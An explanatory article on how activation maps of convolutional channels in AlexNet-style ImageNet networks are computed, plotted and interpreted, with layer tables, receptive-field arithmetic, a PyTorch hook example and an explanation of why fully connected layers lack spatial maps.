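# Activation maps of convolutional channels in ImageNet networks, and why fully connected layers cannot be plotted the same way

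## Filters, channels and activations in an ImageNet network

An activation map is a small picture of how strongly one part of an image-recognition network responds at each place in a photograph. The network is convolutional, which means it has a stack of layers that turn grids of numbers into new grids by multiplying and adding. Training on labelled examples sets the multipliers, called weights, and researchers draw activation maps to find out what the training has produced. The maps are easy to read because a bright spot at the upper left of the map corresponds to something at the upper left of the photograph. Many of these networks end in a few fully connected layers, which cannot be plotted the same way. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues observed in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) that the order of the units in a fully connected layer is irrelevant, so a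 plot of them has no spatial meaning.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. "ImageNet classification" usually means the task in an annual competition that began in 2010 and used a subset of the collection. A program receives a photograph and has to name the object in it, choosing from 1,000 classes. From 2012 the training set for this task comprised 1,281,167 images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, with another 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and other search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm them by vote. When they checked 1,500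 of the test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. Some classes are much narrower than others, and 120 are breeds of dog.

Each image has one label, such as "tabby", even if the picture shows other things too. In the classification task, the network is trained without being given the location of the labeled object, so the spatial layout of its activation maps has to come from how its layers work.

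AlexNet, named after Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto, changed the field's view of this task. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported a top-5 error of 15.3% in the 2012 competition, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the program's five best guesses.) Until then, most computer vision researchers had expected a recognition system to need careful design by hand. In a later preface to the paper, the three recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

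AlexNet became the standard object of study partly because of that result and partly because it was easy to obtain. Training it took five to six days on two graphics processors, but the makers of Caffe, a free neural network package, distributed a trained copy of a near-identical network that anyone could download. The timing also mattered. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first attempts to visualize convolutional networks to 2013, the year after the competition.

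AlexNet is outdated as a classifier. In 2016, Grün and colleagues compared its top-1 error of 41.8% with 23.4% for ResNet-101, a newer convolutional network. Most large vision models are now transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention, though convolutional networks remain common where a model has to be small or fast. AlexNet is still a good example to study because it is simple enough to understand as a whole, with eight layers that have weights and a single path from input to output.

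### What a convolutional layer computes

The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of grids of equal height and width. For the first layer there are three grids, which hold the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The layer has a set of filters, and each filter is a small block of learned weights. The layer places a filter over one window of the input, multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter to the next window and does the same again. For filter $k$ the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

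$$a_k(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=0}^{K-1}\sum_{v=0}^{K-1} w_k(c,u,v)\;x_c(si+u,\;sj+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is input grid number $c$, $K$ is the width of the filter, $b_k$ is the bias and $s$ is the stride, the number of input positions the filter moves at each step. The layer uses the same weights $w_k$ at every position $(i, j)$, so a single filter produces a grid of outputs, called a channel. Each number in the grid is a unit, and its value for a particular image is its activation. The channels of one layer form the input stack of the next.

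The network's nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The activations are therefore never negative, which is useful to know when plotting them. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose ReLU because it speeds up training. In their test on a smaller four-layer network, the version with ReLUs reached 25% training error several times faster than one with the older tanh function.

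For example, a filter might have one input channel, three identical rows of weights, (−1, 0, 1), and a bias of zero. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. If the patch's right-hand column is 1 and its other columns are 0, each row contributes 1 and the output is 3. The mirror image of that patch gives a sum of −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter's channel is therefore bright along vertical edges that go from dark to light, left to right, and black elsewhere. In a real network, the weights are set by training rather than by hand.

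A filter has to fit inside its input, so the output grid tends to be smaller than the input grid. The loss adds up. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a 240 × 240 image that passes through ten layers of 5 × 5 filters and comes out at 200 × 200, with about 30% of its area gone, all of it from the borders. The usual remedy is padding, a frame of zeros around the input that lets the filter sit partly over the edge. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive the general rule by counting the places where a filter can stand:

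$$\text{output}=\left\lfloor\frac{\text{input}-\text{kernel}+2\times\text{padding}}{\text{stride}}\right\rfloor+1$$

"Kernel" is another word for the filter's block of weights, and in the formula it means the width of that block. The brackets mean rounding down. If the last step would carry the filter past the edge, the layer ignores a strip of the input. AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 filters, a stride of 4 and no padding. In Caffe's version the input is 227 pixels wide, so the output width is (227 − 11 + 0) / 4 + 1 = 55, with no rounding needed. The original paper gives the input width as 224 pixels, which would make the output width 54.

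Pooling shrinks the grids further. A pooling layer also slides a window over its input, but it has no weights and handles each channel separately. Max pooling, the usual kind, outputs the largest value in each window. AlexNet's pooling windows are 3 × 3 and are two positions apart, so neighbouring windows overlap. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this overlap reduced top-1 error by 0.4 percentage points and top-5 error by 0.3. The size rule for convolution also applies to pooling, with padding set to zero, so a 55 × 55 channel becomes (55 − 3) / 2 + 1 = 27 wide.

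### What a fully connected layer computes

A fully connected layer takes a plain list of numbers $x$ and returns another list,

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row for each output unit and one column for each input value, and $b$ is a list of biases. Every unit has its own weight for every input. If the input is a stack of grids, the network first flattens it, writing all the numbers out in one long line. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the same operation works for an image, a sound clip or an unordered collection of measurements, because it treats all the axes of the data alike and takes no account of which values were neighbours.

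A convolution can also be written as a matrix, as Dumoulin and Visin do for a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 input. The flattened input has 16 numbers and the output has 4, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same nine filter weights, shifted to different positions, and seven zeros. In a fully connected layer of the same size, all 64 entries could differ. A convolutional layer, before its nonlinearity, is therefore a fully connected layer in which most of the weights must be zero and the rest must repeat from position to position.

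AlexNet's first convolutional layer uses 34,848 weights, excluding biases, to compute 290,400 outputs from 154,587 inputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 45 billion weights.

### The example network, layer by layer

Yosinski and colleagues published their paper with a program called the Deep Visualization Toolbox and a trained network to run in it. The network is AlexNet with one small change in the order of operations, trained on the 2012 ImageNet dataset. *Filter visualization*, a code example included with Caffe, lists the layer sizes for the same design. The counts of values and weights in the table were calculated by multiplying those sizes, and the weight counts exclude biases.

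| Layer | Operation | Output | Values | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | colour image | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 | |
| conv1 | 11 × 11 filters, stride 4 | 96 channels of 55 × 55 | 290,400 | 34,848 |
| pool1 | 3 × 3 maximum, stride 2 | 96 channels of 27 × 27 | 69,984 | |
| conv2 | 5 × 5 filters, padding 2 | 256 channels of 27 × 27 | 186,624 | 307,200 |
| pool2 | 3 × 3 maximum, stride 2 | 256 channels of 13 × 13 | 43,264 | |
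| conv3 | 3 × 3 filters, padding 1 | 384 channels of 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 884,736 |
| conv4 | 3 × 3 filters, padding 1 | 384 channels of 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 663,552 |
| conv5 | 3 × 3 filters, padding 1 | 256 channels of 13 × 13 | 43,264 | 442,368 |
| pool5 | 3 × 3 maximum, stride 2 | 256 channels of 6 × 6 | 9,216 | |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
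| fc8 | fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

Going down the table, the grids shrink and the number of channels mostly grows until fc6, which has no grid. The 9,216 inputs to fc6 are the 256 channels of 6 × 6 written out in a line. The fully connected layers hold about 96% of the weights, but activation maps show units, and nearly all the units are in layers that have a grid.

Conv2, conv4 and conv5 have fewer weights than the usual formula for a convolutional layer gives. Krizhevsky and colleagues had processors with only 3 GB of memory each, so they split the network across two of them and connected the halves only at certain layers. Each conv2 filter therefore covers 48 of the 96 channels in the layer below, and each conv4 or conv5 filter covers 192 of 384. Caffe's version keeps this split.

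The table leaves out two normalization steps, which do not change any sizes. Each divides an activation by a quantity that grows with the activations at the same position in a few neighbouring channels, so a strong response in one channel damps the others. The small change in order is that Krizhevsky and colleagues normalized before pooling, while the toolbox network normalizes afterwards. Neighbouring channels are those with nearby numbers, and they describe this numbering as arbitrary and fixed before training.

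The 1,000 outputs of fc8 correspond to the 1,000 classes. A final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Caffe's example runs a photograph of a cat through the network, and the five most probable classes are tabby, tiger cat, Egyptian cat, red fox and lynx.

### Weights, synthesized images and activations

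People use "visualization" for several different methods of making pictures from such a network, and the pictures often appear side by side.

One way to examine a filter is to draw its weights, which requires no photograph. Caffe's example first draws the 96 filters of conv1, each as a colour picture of 11 × 11 pixels. This works well because conv1's three input channels are red, green and blue. The pictures are mostly blobs of colour and striped edge patterns at various angles. In the next layer, each filter has 48 input channels, none of which is a colour, so the code draws each filter as a row of 48 grey squares. It shows only 48 of the 256 filters, but that still makes 2,304 squares, and it is hard to learn much from them.

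One can also synthesize an image that excites a chosen unit. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks in 2013. The weights stay fixed and the image changes. Starting from some image $x$, a program computes how the unit's activation $a$ would change with each pixel and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it,

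$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

with $\eta$ as the size of the step, and repeats this many times. Left to itself the procedure tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns that look like nothing in nature. Yosinski and colleagues got more recognizable results by adding a correction to the steps, for instance a slight blur. A synthesized image always has the shape of an input image, whatever unit it belongs to, so the method works for fc6 as well as for conv5. It gives a picture of what a fully connected unit prefers, but not a picture of the layer's response to a given photograph.

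To plot the activations of a convolutional channel, one runs a single photograph through the network and displays the channel's values as shades of grey. The result can resemble the heat maps from another technique covered in the survey by Grün and colleagues. In that technique, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded how much the network's output changed at each position. Such a heat map shows how much each region matters to the output, and it requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square. An activation map needs only one run, which computes all of the channel's values.

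For the cat photograph, Caffe's code draws 36 of the 96 channels of conv1 as small grey tiles, then 36 channels of conv2 and every channel of conv3, conv4 and conv5. For fc6 and fc7, it instead plots each layer's 4,096 values as a line, in the order they happen to be stored, and adds a histogram of the positive values.

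## How activation maps are made: the 2015 Deep Visualization Toolbox

Drawing activation maps takes no extra training and very little code. The network already computes every value in the maps when it classifies an image, so a program only has to save one layer's output and turn the numbers into shades of grey. Yosinski and colleagues find the plots informative despite their simplicity. Because their network has a single path from input to output, a plot of a whole layer leaves out nothing that influences the classification.

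### From a photograph to a sheet of tiles

The toolbox network takes photographs in the same form as its training images, which means 227 × 227 pixels with the average of the training images subtracted pixel by pixel. Caffe's example runs ten crops of the photograph through the network, following Krizhevsky and colleagues, but draws maps only for the centre crop. An overlay of these maps therefore lines up with that crop, not with the whole photograph.

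The program then runs the image forward and stores the output of the chosen layer as an array of channels × height × width. For conv5 that is 256 × 13 × 13. Each channel becomes a picture with one pixel per unit, and a simple rule converts an activation $a$ into a grey level $g$ between 0 (black) and 255 (white):

$$g=255\times\frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum can come from a single channel or from the whole layer, and the choice greatly changes the picture.

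The toolbox arranges the 256 pictures of conv5 in a 16 × 16 grid, row by row in order of channel number. Each picture is 13 pixels wide, so the sheet is 16 × 13 = 208 pixels wide. The smallest square grid that holds the 96 channels of conv1 is 10 × 10, with four places empty. Each conv1 picture is 55 pixels wide, so the sheet measures 550 × 550 pixels before any gaps between tiles. Conv1 has more activations than any other layer of the network, so any layer fits on a computer screen. A pixel's position within its tile corresponds to a position in the photograph, while the tile's position on the sheet depends only on the channel's number. Counting from zero, channel 151 of conv5 is in the tenth row and eighth column because 151 = 9 × 16 + 7.

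To inspect one channel, the viewer enlarges its tile, often to the size of the photograph, and places it beside or over the photograph. A notebook for the textbook Deep Learning with Python has code that makes such an overlay for a related kind of heat map. The code resizes the small grid to match the photograph, converts its values to colours, multiplies the colours by 0.4 so that the photograph stays visible, and adds them to the photograph's pixel values.

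In PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, the usual way to store a layer's output is with a forward hook, a function that PyTorch runs each time the layer finishes computing. According to PyTorch's documentation of *register_module_forward_hook*, the hook receives three arguments (the layer, its input and its output) and can be removed through a handle. The sketch below uses the AlexNet in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images. That version differs from the toolbox network in some layer sizes, but its conv5 also produces 256 channels of 13 × 13.

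```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import alexnet, AlexNet_Weights

weights = AlexNet_Weights.DEFAULT
net = alexnet(weights=weights).eval()
stored = {}

def keep(layer, inputs, output):
    stored["conv5"] = output.detach().clone()

conv5 = net.get_submodule("features.10")
handle = conv5.register_forward_hook(keep)

photo = Image.open("cat.jpg").convert("RGB")
batch = weights.transforms()(photo).unsqueeze(0)
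with torch.no_grad():
    net(batch)
handle.remove()

maps = stored["conv5"].squeeze(0).relu()   # 256 x 13 x 13
maps = maps / maps.max()                   # one scale for the layer
sheet = maps.reshape(16, 16, 13, 13).permute(0, 2, 1, 3)
sheet = sheet.reshape(208, 208)
Image.fromarray((sheet * 255).byte().numpy()).save("conv5.png")
```

The call to `transforms()` prepares the photograph as these weights require, including a centre crop. The `permute` and `reshape` steps near the end tile the maps without gaps.

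### Scaling, ReLU and enlargement

Suppose a layer has two channels of four units each. The table shows their activations and the resulting grey levels when the program scales the whole layer together and when it scales each channel separately.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0, 20, 40, 80 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Grey levels, whole layer on one scale | 0, 64, 128, 255 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
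| Grey levels, each channel on its own scale | 0, 64, 128, 255 | 0, 64, 128, 255 |

On a common scale, channel B looks black. On its own scale, it looks exactly like channel A, although its activations are 200 times weaker. Scaling each channel separately is useful for studying the layout within one channel, but it hides which channels responded strongly. Printing each channel's maximum beside its tile would solve this problem but add some clutter.

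Yosinski and colleagues found such differences in real networks when they averaged the activations of conv1's edge filters over the ImageNet validation set and four separately trained networks. The five filters for the coarsest stripes averaged 90, and the five for the finest stripes averaged 5.4. If conv1 were scaled as a whole with 90 as white, 5.4 would have a grey level of 15, close to black, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network hardly responds to fine detail. In later layers, most channels have similar averages, but a few have unusually large or small ones. With joint scaling, a single very active channel can darken all the others.

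Caffe's example puts all the channels in a plot on one scale, but *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, the chapter on this subject in the current edition of Deep Learning with Python, scales each channel separately. Its code subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. Both channels in the table would come out with grey levels of about 52, 96, 139 and 225. The grey level for zero varies from channel to channel, so black no longer means "no response". The exception is a channel that is zero everywhere, which the code leaves black. The notebook for the first edition had no such exception, and its output includes a warning about an invalid division, because a channel of zeros has a standard deviation of zero.

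MathWorks, which makes the numerical software MATLAB, uses both kinds of scaling in its tutorial *Visualize Activations of a Convolutional Neural Network*. The tutorial scales a whole layer together for the sheet of tiles, then rescales any channel it enlarges. A MathWorks blog post stretches the contrast after ReLU, which makes moderate activations easier to see but turns the strongest few all white, so the viewer cannot tell them apart.

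Scaling also matters when comparing two photographs. To test two channels that appear to respond to eyes, MathWorks runs a second photograph of a face, with one eye closed, through the network and sets the maps side by side. The code scales the maps for each photograph separately, so a closed eye that produced half the activation of an open one might look just as bright. The comparison can still show where the channels respond in each face, but comparing strengths requires one scale for both photographs. Video also needs a shared scale, because a channel with a steady activation will flicker if the program calculates a new scale for every frame.

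The values can also be plotted either before or after ReLU. After ReLU, the hand-made filter from the previous section shows only edges from dark to light. Before ReLU, if its lowest sum, −3, is drawn as black and its highest, 3, as white, an even patch is mid-grey, edges from dark to light are lighter, and edges from light to dark are darker. The plot before ReLU contains more information about the filter, but it includes negative values that the next layer never receives. It is also easy to misread, because a dark area can mean a strongly negative sum rather than no response. Caffe's plots all show values after ReLU.

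Some programs plot rectified values when the programmer wanted the values from before the ReLU. In torchvision's AlexNet, ReLU works in place, which means that it overwrites the convolution's output instead of using new memory. A hook that keeps only a reference to that output will hold rectified values once the ReLU has run. A user who noticed this in AlexNet suspected a bug in PyTorch and opened the forum thread *Layer's output is inconsistent with next layer's input_value*. A reply in another thread, *Pretrained VGG*, explains that the in-place operation changes the stored data directly. Calling `detach()` is not enough, because the result shares its memory with the original. The code in *Forward hooks on sequential nodes giving same output* called it, and the recorded values still matched the output of the ReLU that followed. The `clone()` in the sketch above copies the values into separate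 memory.

Enlarging a map can also mislead. When a 13 × 13 map is stretched over a photograph 227 pixels wide, each unit covers a square about 17 pixels wide. MathWorks, in an overview of viewing methods, rates the resolution of activation maps as low. The simplest way to enlarge a map is to repeat each value, which produces a mosaic of squares and makes the coarseness obvious. Caffe's example displays its tiles this way. Smooth methods fill the space between units with intermediate values. If three neighbouring units have activations of 0, 80 and 0, a fourfold linear enlargement gives 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 60, 40, 20, 0, but the network never computed the 20, the 40 or the 60. On a photograph, the result is a soft blob with a clear peak and a rounded outline that may seem to follow the edge of an object, though the map has only one number for that whole neighbourhood.

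### Channels that stay black

A black tile for one photograph is normal. The first-edition notebook for Deep Learning with Python shows more blank channels in deeper layers for its cat picture, and explains that the image lacks the patterns those filters encode.

A channel that stays black for every photograph may belong to a dead filter. For example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the products of the earlier filter with rows of (−1, 0, 1) add up to at most 3. If training had moved its bias from 0 to −4, the total could never rise above −1, and ReLU would turn every output into zero. The filter would also stay that way, because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and a small change has no effect while the total is below zero on every training image. A common cause is a learning rate (the size of the training steps) so high that one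 large step pushes a filter's total below zero for every image. A filter in a deeper layer can recover if the layers beneath it change enough to push its total above zero, but a filter in the first layer cannot, because its inputs are pixels, which training does not change.

Recording a channel's largest activation over a large set of images is a better test of whether its filter is dead than looking at a sheet of tiles, because a working filter can produce a black tile. Channel B in the table above is active but looks black on a common scale, and a filter for a rare pattern might give zeros on a thousand photographs and respond to the next one.

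In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used such pictures to improve AlexNet's design. They found that its first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and that the stride of 4 had left artefacts in the second layer. They then shrank the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and halved the stride. The new filters were more distinctive and included fewer "dead" features, and the network classified images more accurately. They judged the filters by appearance, so the output of a "dead" feature was not necessarily always zero.

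### The toolbox and its panes

The toolbox grew out of a demonstration at the 2014 NIPS machine learning conference. In *Playing with Convnets*, Yosinski and Lipson connected a video camera to a trained convolutional network and let visitors watch the activations they caused and the resulting classifications. They wrote that researchers had been retraining and adapting AlexNet for two years but generally saw only its error figures, not its inner workings. They had found the live display "surprisingly fun and informative".

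Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*, an index entry that reproduces the program's instructions, dates the code repository to April 2015, two months before the paper. The program runs on Caffe and accepts input from image files or a webcam. With a webcam, users can watch the maps change as they move an object around the frame, cover part of it or hold it next to something else. When users select a layer and then a channel within it, the panes update to show that channel. They can also select pooling and normalization layers to compare a map before and after each of those steps.

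| Pane | What it shows | When the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the webcam frame or image file | live |
| Whole layer | every channel of the chosen layer, as tiles | live |
| Selected channel | one tile, enlarged | live |
| Backward pass | the pixels behind the selected activation, by deconvolution or backpropagation | live |
| Synthesized images | nine artificial images that excite the channel | in advance |
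| Top images | the nine training-set patches with the highest activations | in advance |
| Deconvolved top images | the parts of those nine patches that drove the activation | in advance |

The live panes show how the network responds to the current camera image, while each channel's stored pictures stay the same. Having both is useful because either can mislead alone. In an example from Yosinski and colleagues, the top nine images for a conv5 channel all showed dogs, but the live map also lit up on flowers printed on a blanket.

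Only panes that can be computed quickly can be live. One forward run fills the whole-layer and selected-channel panes, and one backward run fills the pane beneath them. Finding the top images for a channel is much slower, because any photograph in the training set could be one of them, so the program has to run them all. According to the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, going through the 1.3 million images took 40 hours, or about nine images a second. That single pass covered every unit in the network, so the time per unit was short, but the whole pass was too slow to run each time a user clicked on a channel.

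Synthesized images also take a lot of computation because there are so many of them and each needs many forward and backward runs through the network. Yosinski and colleagues made nine for each of the network's 1,376 convolutional channels and 9,192 fully connected units (including the 1,000 outputs), or about 95,000 in total. The program therefore loads the images from files made beforehand. With the default network, users download 230 MB of weights and 1.1 GB of images.

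The forward and backward panes work with any model that runs in Caffe, after a change to a settings file. The stored pictures come only with the default network, so users of other models have to compute their own. This includes users of GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, two convolutional networks for which the toolbox provides a download script.

### Deconvolution and regularized optimization

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method traces an activation back to the pixels that produced it. The program keeps the chosen activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero and works backwards through the network. A pooling layer outputs only the largest value in each window, so the program records that value's position during the forward run. If a window contained 1, 5, 2 and 0, the returning value goes to the position of the 5 and the other positions get zero. The program then sets negative values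 to zero and applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. It repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, and the result looks like a fragment of the original photograph. Backpropagation, the toolbox's alternative, computes how the activation would change with each pixel. The two methods differ mainly at ReLU, where backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever the forward activation was zero, while deconvolution blocks it wherever the returning signal is itself negative.

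Regularized optimization is the method behind the synthesized images. Yosinski and colleagues follow each of the steps described in the previous section with a correction $r_\theta$:

$$x\leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Yosinski and colleagues tried four corrections. The first shrinks all pixel values slightly, to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating. The second blurs the image, which removes fine repetitive patterns. The third sets pixels with small values to zero, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation, so that the background stays empty. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would take a separate forward run for every pixel, more than 51,000 in all, so the program estimates it by multiplying the pixel's value by its derivative. After reviewing 300 random combinations of settings, they kept four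 that gave different styles of image. The combination they liked best used only a very slight shrinking and a blur on every fourth step. These settings reflect what people find recognizable, so a synthesized image depends on its makers' taste as well as on the network.

### Earlier displays and current tools

Yann LeCun's group had already plotted the feature maps of its handwritten-digit recognizers in the 1990s, when the networks were small enough to fit into one figure. Zeiler and Fergus noted in 2013 that visualizations of learned features had mostly stopped at the first layer. Their figures show the nine strongest activations of each channel in the deeper layers, both as image patches and as deconvolutions. The 2015 toolbox adopted both displays and put them beside a live activation map.

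The toolbox is now mainly of historical interest. As of February 2024, the last change to its repository recorded by Ecosyste.ms was from January 2020. To run the toolbox with all its panes, users have to compile a modified branch of Caffe. The instructions also mention a ready-made container, but a short script like the one above is faster for someone who only wants to see activation maps.

Current teaching material covers these methods in separate examples. The MathWorks tutorial draws activation maps for SqueezeNet in MATLAB, and *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* (Watson and Chollet, 2025) still teaches them in the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python*. For synthesized images, *Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020) gives a worked example that runs on Keras 3. *Feature Visualization* explains that such an image can be optimized for one unit at one position, a whole channel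 or an entire layer. An image optimized for a whole channel, as in the Keras example, tends to repeat its pattern across the frame because every position counts towards the total.

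## Why a position in the map corresponds to a position in the image

The toolbox draws a channel by putting the activation from row $i$ and column $j$ of the layer's output at row $i$ and column $j$ of the tile. This produces a picture of the photograph because of two properties of convolutional layers, locality and weight sharing.

### Locality and weight sharing

Locality means that each unit depends only on one window of the layer's input. In conv1, the unit at row 0 and column 0 gets its value from the 11 × 11 pixels in the top left corner of the photograph. The window for the next unit to the right is four pixels further right, and the window for the next unit down is four pixels lower. Each unit therefore corresponds to a place in the photograph, and the units are arranged in the grid in the same order as those places.

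Weight sharing means the filter uses the same weights in every window, so all the units of a channel measure the same pattern. If a conv1 channel is bright at the top left and dark at the bottom right, the difference must come from the pixels, because nothing else differs between the units at those two positions.

Some networks use "locally connected" layers, which have locality but no weight sharing, so each unit has its own window and its own weights. In a plot of such a layer, each cell still corresponds to a place in the image, but one cell might measure vertical edges and the next one patches of red. A viewer could not tell whether the image or the weights made one cell brighter than its neighbor. Sharing weights without locality does not produce a map either, because a filter as large as its input fits in only one place and yields a single number.

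Yosinski and colleagues explain the layout of their plots similarly. Convolutional filters respect "the underlying geometry of the input", so each channel's activations are also arranged spatially.

### Translation equivariance

Locality and weight sharing have a precise consequence: if the photograph shifts, the map shifts with it. This property is translation equivariance. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, defines it as an equation that must hold for every shift,

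$$F(\mathrm{Shift}(X))=\mathrm{Shift}(F(X))$$

where $X$ is the image and $F$ is the part of the network that computes the map. In other words, shifting the image and then computing the map gives the same result as computing the map and then shifting it. Equivariance is easy to confuse with invariance, which means that the output does not change at all, $F(\mathrm{Shift}(X))=F(X)$. A classifier's answer should be invariant, since a cat at the left of the frame is still a cat, but an invariant map would be useless for finding the cat.

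The proof for stride 1 takes a few lines. In one dimension, with one input channel, a convolutional layer computes

$$a(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_{u}w(u)\,x(i+u)\Big)$$

Shifting the input $d$ places to the right gives a new input $x'(i)=x(i-d)$. The layer's new output is

$$a'(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_{u}w(u)\,x(i-d+u)\Big)=a(i-d)$$

which is the old output shifted $d$ places to the right. The last step works only because $w(u)$ and $b$ are the same at every position. If each position had its own weights, the sum at position $i$ would use the weights for $i$, while $a(i-d)$ uses the weights for $i-d$. In two dimensions the argument is the same with a second index. It leaves out the edges of the image, where a shift pushes some values out of the frame and brings new ones in.

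ReLU, max pooling with a stride of 1 and normalization across channels are also equivariant, because each applies the same rule at every position. A chain of equivariant steps is itself equivariant, so a stack of many such layers is equivariant as long as every stride is 1.

The rule does not hold for most shifts when the stride is above 1. The table shows a filter that detects a step up from 0 to 1, applied to a short row of numbers. The filter has the weights (−1, +1) and a bias of zero, and is followed by a ReLU.

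| Shift | Input | Output, stride 1 | Output, stride 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 place | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 places | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 places | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

With stride 1, the single 1 in the output moves as far as the input does. With stride 2, the layer computes only every other value. In the original input, the step falls between two windows, so the output is zero everywhere. Shifting the input by one place produces a 1 in the output, and shifting it one more place makes the output all zeros again.

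The stride-2 outputs still follow a pattern. Between a shift of one place and a shift of three places, the input moves by two and the output by one. In general, if the stride is $s$ and the input shifts by $d=sm$ places, the layer computes

$$a'(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_{u}w(u)\,x(si-sm+u)\Big)=a(i-m)$$

so the output shifts by $m$ places. For any other $d$, the filter lands on windows that it skipped the first time. Zhang calls this periodic shift-equivariance.

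Strides multiply from layer to layer. The example network has strides of 4, 2 and 2 up to conv5, so the conv5 map moves by whole cells only when the photograph moves by a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically. One in 256 possible shifts meets this condition. The last pooling layer raises the combined stride to 32 and lowers the share to one in 1,024.

### Finding the pixels behind a cell

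A unit in conv1 depends on 11 × 11 pixels, and a unit in a deeper layer depends on many more, because each of its inputs has a window of its own. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of the receptive field in a network with a single path. For a layer $L$, with filter or pooling widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, it is

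$$r_L=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

It is easier to apply one layer at a time. Let $j_l$ be the cumulative stride, which is the distance in pixels between the windows of neighbouring units, and let $c_l$ be the pixel at the centre of the first unit's window. Starting from $r_0=1$, $j_0=1$ and $c_0=0$ for a single pixel,

$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=s_l\,j_{l-1},\qquad c_l=c_{l-1}+\Big(\tfrac{k_l-1}{2}-p_l\Big)j_{l-1}$$

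where $p_l$ is the padding. Padding does not affect the size of the receptive field, only where it lies. The table applies the three rules to the example network, with pixels and units numbered from zero.

| Layer | Width | Stride | Padding | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Centre of unit $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 5 + 4*i* |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 8 | 9 + 8*i* |
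| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 51 | 8 | 9 + 8*i* |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67 | 16 | 17 + 16*i* |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 16 | 17 + 16*i* |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 131 | 16 | 17 + 16*i* |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 163 | 16 | 17 + 16*i* |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 195 | 32 | 33 + 32*i* |
| fc6 | 6 | – | 0 | 355 | – | 113 |

The 163 pixels for conv5 are pool2's 67 plus 2 × 16 = 32 for each of three layers. ReLU and normalization don't change this size, because they combine values only from a single position. Araujo and colleagues list 195 pixels and a spacing of 32 for a TensorFlow version of AlexNet, which matches the pool5 row.

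The fc6 row describes the layer as a 6 × 6 filter on a 6 × 6 grid, which leaves only one position. Its receptive field is 355 pixels wide, larger than the 227-pixel image. Every fc6 unit can therefore depend on every pixel, so no unit corresponds to a particular part of the image.

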